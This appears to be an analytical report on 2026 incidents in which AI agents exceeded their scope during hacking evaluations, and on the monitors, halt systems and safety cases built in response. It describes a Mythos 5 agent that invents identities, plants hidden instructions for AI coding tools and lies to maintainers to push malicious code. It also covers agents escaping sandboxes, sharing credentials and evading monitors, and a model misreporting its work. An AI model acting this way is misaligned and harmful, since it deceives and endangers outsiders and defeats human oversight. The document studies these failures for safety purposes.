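The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which assume that the runs were independent. On that assumption, Mythos 5 was probably more likely to overstep than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two had the same true rate, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs with overstepping less than 2% of the time. The numbers are too small to estimate how much more likely it was. They are even less informative about the other five models, which averaged about nine runs each. A model that oversteps in one run in five would have a 13% chance of completing nine runs without overstepping.

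The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent published its own account credentials so that other agents could use them. Because one agent's overstepping made it easier for later agents to overstep, the true rates are less certain than the table suggests.

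### Deceiving people to finish a task

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent failed to reach its target by the permitted routes and searched GitHub, where it found a public software project that it wrongly took to be connected to the exercise. The agent planned to put malicious code into the project and wait for a machine in the exercise to download it as an update, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target trusts.

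The agent needed the project's maintainers to approve the code, so it researched them, invented several people and used the false identities to vouch for the change. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read them. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and then had one of its invented people support the denial. The agent planned to delay the supporting message so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces.

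Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, since the agent needed a person's approval and lying was a way to get it. Mythos 5 had published malicious software during Anthropic's tests, but Radar Digital reports that Anthropic had not seen a comparable attempt to manipulate real people before.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to describing such agents as "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mitchell is right that people chose to give these agents internet access. But AISI asked them to attack a simulated network, and inventing witnesses to mislead a stranger goes well beyond that. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out in the same article that developers have enormous financial incentives to prevent this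 behaviour but still can't.

The deception also matters for permission checks, because an agent that will lie to a maintainer to get approval might lie to its own user for the same reason. A person can't reliably judge whether to allow an action if the agent gives them false information about it.

### The people who stopped it

A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated analysis environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment but got no further. A maintainer rejected the change. The run eventually timed out, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

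Human review did better here than in Anthropic's study of permission requests, where testers let through 86% of dangerous commands. Maintainers care about their projects and have good reason to distrust code from strangers. The agent used fake supporters to try to overcome this distrust, and another maintainer might have believed them. If maintainers caught 95% of such attempts, and the attempts were independent, an agent that tried 14 projects would have a slightly better than even chance of getting its code into at least one. The maintainer in this test had also never agreed to act as a safeguard for a government experiment.

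AISI learned of the problem because the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. If the agent had not used Tor, it might have continued for longer, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

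### The causes

AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Tasks that seemed impossible had already pushed OpenAI's agents towards breaking rules. The faulty prompts may have made overstepping more common, but some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

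AISI also blames the agents' persistence, the open internet access and the lack of explicit limits. It says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive outsiders. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. There had been recent warnings. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity in its test began, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations and OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

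A follow-up investigation tested how much an explicit limit would have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the malicious code, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from. Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

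A clear prohibition would therefore probably have prevented most of these attacks, while better information about the maintainer would have prevented few. The remaining rate of 12% is far too high for a system with access to real people, and with only 25 runs the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that limits usually come from the user's or developer's instructions rather than from a summary, so a limit given in those instructions might work better.

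Timing also mattered. Radar Digital reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% when researchers inserted a thought about harm to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, it stopped without prompting in just 2% of replays.

### What the agent believed

In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent had written that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews, but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

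Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to support its belief that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning, and it closely resembles the bias that Anthropic found in its own incidents.

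When asked after about four edits to the summary, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before. The researchers asked these questions separately from the attack runs, so the answers do not prove that the attacking agent took the harm into account. Tech Times UK reports that, according to AISI, the evidence cannot show whether the reasoning caused the attack or merely justified a plan the model was already following.

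### Whether other models would do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each run began after earlier attempts had failed, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
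|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. It held back mostly because it expected an attack to be impractical, so a more skilled model that reasons the same way might carry one out.

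The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack because it believed nothing was real, but the attacks were still outside its instructions.

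### Containment without relying on restraint

AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits. Its own test had depended on that choice, because nothing blocked the agent from contacting strangers. Under this principle, testers assume that the agent will try to exceed its limits and decide in advance how far it could get. In this test, AISI could have allowed connections only to the sites that supplied the necessary tools, which would have prevented Mythos 5 from emailing the maintainers.

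AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Such controls make tests less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. AISI is now building controls into its cyber ranges that should keep as much realism as possible, and it requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

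AISI is also introducing live monitors and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. It began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and said that work remained.

These measures suit a laboratory, where testers can usually replace an outside service with a copy. A penetration tester can still block every address outside the client's network, but the agent's behaviour on the client's live systems will depend on permission checks, monitoring and its own restraint.

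AISI is sharing its records and the relevant access with METR for an independent review, but METR does not seem to have published any findings. The detailed accounts still come from AISI, which designed the test, and Anthropic, which built the model. Both have published findings that reflect badly on themselves, which makes their accounts more credible. But they shared and discussed their results during the investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate inquiries would be.

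## Whether the missing safeguards would have stopped these incidents

The agents in these tests ran without some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for ordinary customers. The testers had switched off the cyber classifiers, and the agents could act without a permission check. After the incidents, both companies tried to find out how much difference the missing safeguards would have made.

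The main method was a replay, in which a developer feeds the stored record of an incident to a safeguard and counts how many of the agent's actions it would have flagged or blocked. This is better than testing the safeguard on an invented case because it uses what an agent really did. But the record only shows how the agent behaved when nothing stopped it. If a safeguard had blocked the tenth action, the agent might have done something quite different next, so the results for later actions may be about actions it would never have taken.

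Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents. It left out the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because it discovered that incident too late to study it as closely.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged |
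| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught the incident because the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Flagged nothing |

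### Classifiers that block the exercise itself

Anthropic tried the cyber classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or word fragments), while the model was still reading its instructions, so it would never have started the exercise.

The classifiers probably triggered because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Anthropic then scored the models' actions without the instructions to see whether the classifiers would also have caught the attacks. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. If the flags were spread at random, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten turns without being flagged.

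Anthropic concludes that this kind of attack would be very difficult with the classifiers on, which seems right for its ordinary customers. However, the result doesn't show that a classifier can distinguish an attack on a stranger from an attack on a practice machine. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, so the classifiers would have stopped a model that stayed within the exercise just as quickly. The classifiers flag so much legitimate work that Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests.

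The replay is least informative about penetration testers with verified access, who work with relaxed classifiers and are the most likely to run an agent against live systems.

### Auto mode and the missing scope

Auto mode is a more relevant safeguard for these incidents, since Anthropic designed it to stop an agent from doing more than its user wanted. It would have denied most of the actions by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7.

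Anthropic ran a limited number of continuations from the point where auto mode denied an action, to see what the models would do next. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to surveying, without attacking anything new. Its main mistake had been to assume it had permission, which a denial directly corrects. Mythos 5 often tried something similar to the denied action, and auto mode denied that too. Anthropic expects that auto mode would mostly have stopped Mythos 5, but did not run enough continuations to measure how often the model would have got past auto mode.

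Auto mode prompts the user after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, an agent denied 66% of the time would reach three in a row after about seven actions on average, and one denied 55% of the time would take about 11. So the attack would probably have come to a person's attention quickly, or the session would have ended if nobody was there.

Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the attacks could have continued without the user's knowledge. But a user who knows about an attack might still approve it, as the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. A notice that auto mode has just denied three actions should at least get more attention than a routine request.

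The 7% result for the research model is harder to interpret. In the continuations, that model rarely resumed its attack after a denial, so one denial might have been enough to stop it. If auto mode denied 7% of an agent's actions, the agent would have only about a one-in-nine chance of taking 30 actions without a denial. But the agent could still do serious harm in those 30 actions, and Anthropic does not claim that auto mode would have reliably prevented it.

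Anthropic suggests two reasons for the low figure. The research model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises. That exemption is reasonable, because auto mode would otherwise interrupt every exercise. But the prompt did not state a scope, so auto mode had little basis for recognising that the model had moved to machines outside the exercise.

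### How one model's reasoning persuaded another

In Anthropic's offline monitor, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reads the record of an agent's work and flags worrying actions, and a second stage filters the flags. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also uses it to look for unusually reckless behaviour.

The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that the internet it could reach was simulated. Because of this, the monitor treated the activity as permitted and flagged only about 1% of the actions. Anthropic then removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the agent's commands and the results, and the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions.

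If the monitor flagged even 1% of actions, a run of almost 1,900 actions would produce about 19 flags. Anthropic still thinks its monitor would probably have missed the incident. A few scattered flags may be hard to distinguish from the false alarms that any long hacking exercise produces.

Reading an agent's reasoning can help a monitor because the same command can be part of a permitted test or an attack on a stranger, and the reasoning often shows which one the agent thinks it is doing. This helped with Opus 4.7, which wrote that it had found a real company's website. But Mythos 5 was wrong about its situation, and the monitor accepted its explanation despite having the evidence that contradicted it.

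The monitor can therefore fail even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it, as Mythos 5 apparently wasn't. The argument that seems to have persuaded Mythos 5 to continue also persuaded the monitor. Shared mistakes like this can make a monitor much less effective than ordinary tests suggest. Suppose an agent convinces itself that an attack is justified in 1% of its runs, and a monitor misses 10% of attacks in ordinary tests. If the two failures were independent, an attack would go unnoticed in 0.1% of runs. If the agent's argument instead persuades the monitor nine times out of ten, the monitor catches only a tenth of the attacks, and one goes unnoticed in 0.9% of runs.

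Both models came from Anthropic, which may have made them more likely to accept the same argument. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar problem when they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to review OpenAI's agents, because the copies tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A monitor from another company might be harder to persuade, but no one tested this in either case.

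Limiting how much of a model's reasoning a monitor sees may matter more than who built the monitor. When Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, the copies recognised most of them as signs of a real system. Even the model that made the mistake could have usefully checked itself if it had not read its earlier reasoning.

But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would make some attacks harder to catch. The offline monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, commands or results, possibly because they did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed.

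Running the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, would probably have caught all three incidents. It would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms. A large difference between the two results could be a useful warning, because it would mean the agent's actions look acceptable only if its explanation is true. Three incidents are too few to show how well this would work in general.

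Anthropic plans to make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it has added another offline classifier for its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

Even a perfect offline monitor could only have prevented repeats. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and if Anthropic had reviewed the first run before starting the others, it might have prevented the other three attacks. Anthropic could also have warned the company much earlier.

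### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI reports that the classifiers on its customer products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This finding has the same limitation as Anthropic's result. Every ExploitGym task asks for a working attack, so the classifiers would also have flagged agents that stayed inside the sandbox.

OpenAI also tested whether better instructions would have changed the agents' behaviour. It normally gives research models short, general instructions. Models in Codex get more detailed ones, which encourage them to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and they run in Codex's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how likely a model is to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the Codex instructions and harness could reduce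 that likelihood to less than 1% of the baseline.

The 1% is a share of the baseline rate, which OpenAI did not publish. If half the agents attacked outside systems with the short instructions, fewer than one in 200 would do so with the Codex instructions. This reduction fits the experiments by Anthropic and AISI in which explicit prohibitions stopped most attacks. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

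The improvement might still not have prevented the break-in, because among 10,000 agents, a rate just under one in 200 would leave almost 50 willing to attack. Agents on the message board also encouraged each other, so the rate might be higher in a group than among agents working alone.

OpenAI also tried auto-review on runs from the incident. In each run it tested, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI gives no percentage and calls these experiments preliminary too. In normal use, auto-review checks only the actions that need approval. The agents began by misusing a server they were allowed to reach, so auto-review might not have checked the first steps of the attack.

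OpenAI's strongest claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many of the agents wrote openly about going beyond their task. But staff would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June they traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

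Both companies tested their own products after the incidents, when they already knew what the attacks looked like. They also benefit from concluding that their customers are better protected than their test agents were. Anthropic's results are more convincing because it published figures and reported two weaknesses, the low denial rate for the research model and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims. Outsiders can check part of this work by running their own monitors on the Mythos 5 record, which Anthropic has made public. OpenAI's results are encouraging, but it published so few figures that it is difficult to judge how much protection its safeguards would have given.

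### Monitors that can act in time

Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards, and only on a sample of the records. It now has a live monitor that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the monitor detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

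A monitor that detects when an agent leaves the exercise suits hacking tests better than a cyber classifier does, because the agent can attack its assigned target without setting off the monitor. In all of Anthropic's incidents, the model unexpectedly reached the internet, which a monitor can detect without assessing whether the model's explanation is true.

Anthropic says the new monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it doesn't give a detection rate. Anthropic also built the monitor in response to those incidents, so they are an easy test of it. An incident with a different cause would be a more informative test.

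False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that ends the task than for one that only blocks an action. Auto mode needlessly blocks about 0.4% of ordinary actions, which is tolerable because the agent can continue. If a live monitor ended the task at that error rate, almost no run of 1,900 actions would finish. To wrongly end fewer than one such run in ten, it could flag at most about one harmless action in 18,000. A live monitor for long tasks therefore has to respond mainly to fairly clear signs of trouble. An offline monitor can flag weaker signs, since a false alarm only takes time to review.

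Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously. Testers must give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and the monitor should end any run that goes outside that scope. This could have helped with the research model, whose attack looked normal without information about which machines belonged to the exercise.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an expanded monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Each stage uses more computing power than the one before, so OpenAI can check everything without running its most compute-intensive investigation on harmless work.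 OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

An agent could do a lot of damage during a 30-minute delay, so this is weaker protection than blocking an action before it runs. It would still have been fast enough to matter at Hugging Face, where the attack lasted days. The new system covers all training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it. Audits are especially useful because they can find failures that nobody had thought to simulate.

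OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, although the figure varies widely between tasks. If a laboratory with a fixed number of chips monitored all its work at that rate, it would have to do about 17% less work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not reveal what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown. A spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

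Monitoring every run is expensive, and much of the money goes to checking harmless runs, but a developer can't know in advance which runs are harmless. Checking only a sample would cost less, but a developer that reviewed a random 10% of its runs would have a 90% chance of missing any particular attack, even with a perfect monitor.

### Dependence on readable reasoning

Many of these monitors rely at least partly on what the agent writes. Anthropic's offline monitor would have missed the research model's attack without the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's claim of more than a day's warning depends on a system that also reads reasoning. Written reasoning may become less useful to monitors in future.

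UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, describes an OpenAI study that found better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The study predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

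Despite these two findings, a monitor should still use an agent's written reasoning when it reveals a problem, but the absence of worrying reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that the agent is safe. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

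Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy by accident. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that some of its training runs had rewarded or penalised models partly for what they wrote in their chains of thought. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several configuration mistakes and added technical protections to make it less likely to happen again.

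Using monitors during training creates a similar risk. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, training may teach it to avoid detection instead of behaving better. Anthropic therefore modified its live monitor before using it in training. It kept some high-risk training environments paused until it could review them by hand or install an updated version.

Monitors can still see an agent's commands, its network connections and the accounts it uses, even if the agent doesn't explain its actions. Signs like these alerted both OpenAI and AISI, and they are harder to misread when the monitor also has a list of what the agent is allowed to access. The research model's attack looked like part of an ordinary exercise, but if the monitor had a list of the exercise's machines, even a simple rule could have flagged the model's first connection to a machine not on the list.

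## OpenAI's pauses, halt controls and safety cases

Monitors are useful only if the developer stops work when the monitors detect a problem. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra, a model then in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, tests over the previous few days meant the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking skill.

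### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls its highest level Critical. A model reaches it in hacking if it can exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The next level down, High, includes models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

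OpenAI requires most safeguards for a High model only before release. It promises to halt development of a Critical model, but only until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards, which it could do just by writing them down. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

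### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model's development because of its hacking skill.

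OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never announced a full halt, although it can argue that it had already specified the necessary standards before it finalized the rating.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on known browser flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

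A model with this much hacking skill could do serious harm by helping a criminal or by overstepping on its own, and OpenAI tested for both. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added tempting targets to the infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. With its usual safeguards off, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

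That is a big improvement on the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already understood. In different challenges designed by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra still attacked an outsider in about a third of runs, although it usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated.

### The September escape and the second pause

OpenAI had added layers of isolation after the Hugging Face break-in, but an internal research model still escaped containment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of its network traffic and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question.

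The consequences seem to have been minor, but the response went badly. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied here, the run lasted about two hours too long.

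The second pause lasted until 1 October and was broader than the first, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment training. Starting over is expensive, but it makes sense if the model learned the habit during training, because closing the gap in the network would not have removed the habit.

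### Why OpenAI shelved one model and released the next

During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

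Going ahead without permission is a failure of practical alignment, and dishonesty makes it harder to catch because a user who gets a false report has less reason to check the work. Cancelling the release protected customers from both problems, but it did not protect against what the model might do inside OpenAI, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running. In Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Jain acknowledged that development should be safe whether a model is still in the company or already with users.

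OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking and applied what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. On most alignment tests, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. The case for release therefore rests on the safeguards and on the model being roughly as well aligned as one OpenAI had already accepted.

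The same document reports several weaknesses in GPT-6.2 Astra. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also easier to trick, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses.

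Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was itself poorly aligned. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models create harder problems and are better at recognising tests. He concedes that monitors can catch some sabotage and escape attempts when they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much the tests overstate the model's good behaviour, and nobody has measured that well.

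### The rules for training and wider use

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation, which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break. Those models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

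OpenAI is much better off learning of such routes from its own testers than from another company's incident report. But the testers can be only as skilled as the models OpenAI already has, and a new model that gets better at finding flaws during its training could discover a route they all missed. Containment tests are therefore most informative about models no more capable than the testers, and OpenAI has to repeat them as its models improve.

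If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet despite these measures, the job should stop automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The automatic shutdown was also meant to work this way in September, but it failed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each step gives the model more users and usually access to more systems. The first review is particularly valuable because employees may connect a model to the company's code and passwords months before customers can try it.

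### What a 35-second halt can do

OpenAI uses a central system called Control Room to stop jobs, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. A monitor checks a model's reasoning and actions, and if it finds a serious problem, it can send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of rechecking them each time. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate.

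If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. An agent therefore can't keep itself running just by disabling Control Room. Such tampering is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool in July. One fault in Control Room could stop all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once, but that risk seems acceptable.

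Control Room would probably have helped a lot on 20 September, when staff knew about the problem long before the run ended. It could have cut the delay from two and a half hours to less than a minute.

However, a person or a monitor must still order the halt. OpenAI allows staff 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to rule out a false alarm. If they used all of that time, the 35-second halt would make up about 1% of the total delay. A monitor can pause a job much faster because it doesn't have to wait for a person. But if the monitor accepts the agent's explanation, as happened when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, it won't pause the job. Before the Hugging Face break-in, people saw several warnings and let the tests continue, and a faster halt would not have changed their decision.

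In 35 seconds, an agent making three requests a second could make about 100 requests. A halt also does not retrieve stolen data or remove a program that the agent has installed on somebody else's computer. The organisation that owns the computer has to remove the program, so OpenAI needs to notify that organisation quickly.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case for AI as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies the idea earlier, to training. The earlier stage fits the events of the summer, because the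 agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

OpenAI believes a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of earlier incidents. For a model with hacking skill, such a safety case would have to support at least the claims below.

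| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't get out of its sandbox | Skilled attackers, including other models, try for a long time and fail | OpenAI's agents got out in July, and another model did in September |
| Staff will find out quickly if it does | Monitors catch staged escapes that their builders have never seen | No monitor read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
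| Someone will stop the run | Regular drills on real training runs, including nights and weekends | Staff let tests continue after a warning in June, and the automatic shutdown failed in September |
| The model will rarely try to get out | Tests with impossible tasks and tempting targets | Training had rewarded some agents for getting round obstacles |
| The developer has dealt with the causes of past incidents | Investigations that outsiders can check, and training experiments | OpenAI identified likely causes but did not show how much each contributed |

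A safety case for release would also need evidence that criminals can't get much help from the model, including evidence about refusals, classifiers and stolen accounts. These matter far less during training because only staff can use the model then.

The claims also have to be consistent with one another. A developer can't argue that an escape is acceptable because a monitor will catch it if the escaped model can interfere with the monitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework already requires the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards to hold up against any ability or tendency of the model to undermine them.

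OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as for an aircraft's or a nuclear plant's. Evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, may be of little use in judging a successor that can find different flaws. Hacking skill adds to the difficulty because a model trying to finish a task, unlike a physical hazard such as metal fatigue, may search for the weakest point in its sandbox.

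A developer would need about 30,000 independent test runs without a single escape to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 leads to an escape. Even that would not be enough for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents, and the result would mean little if the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

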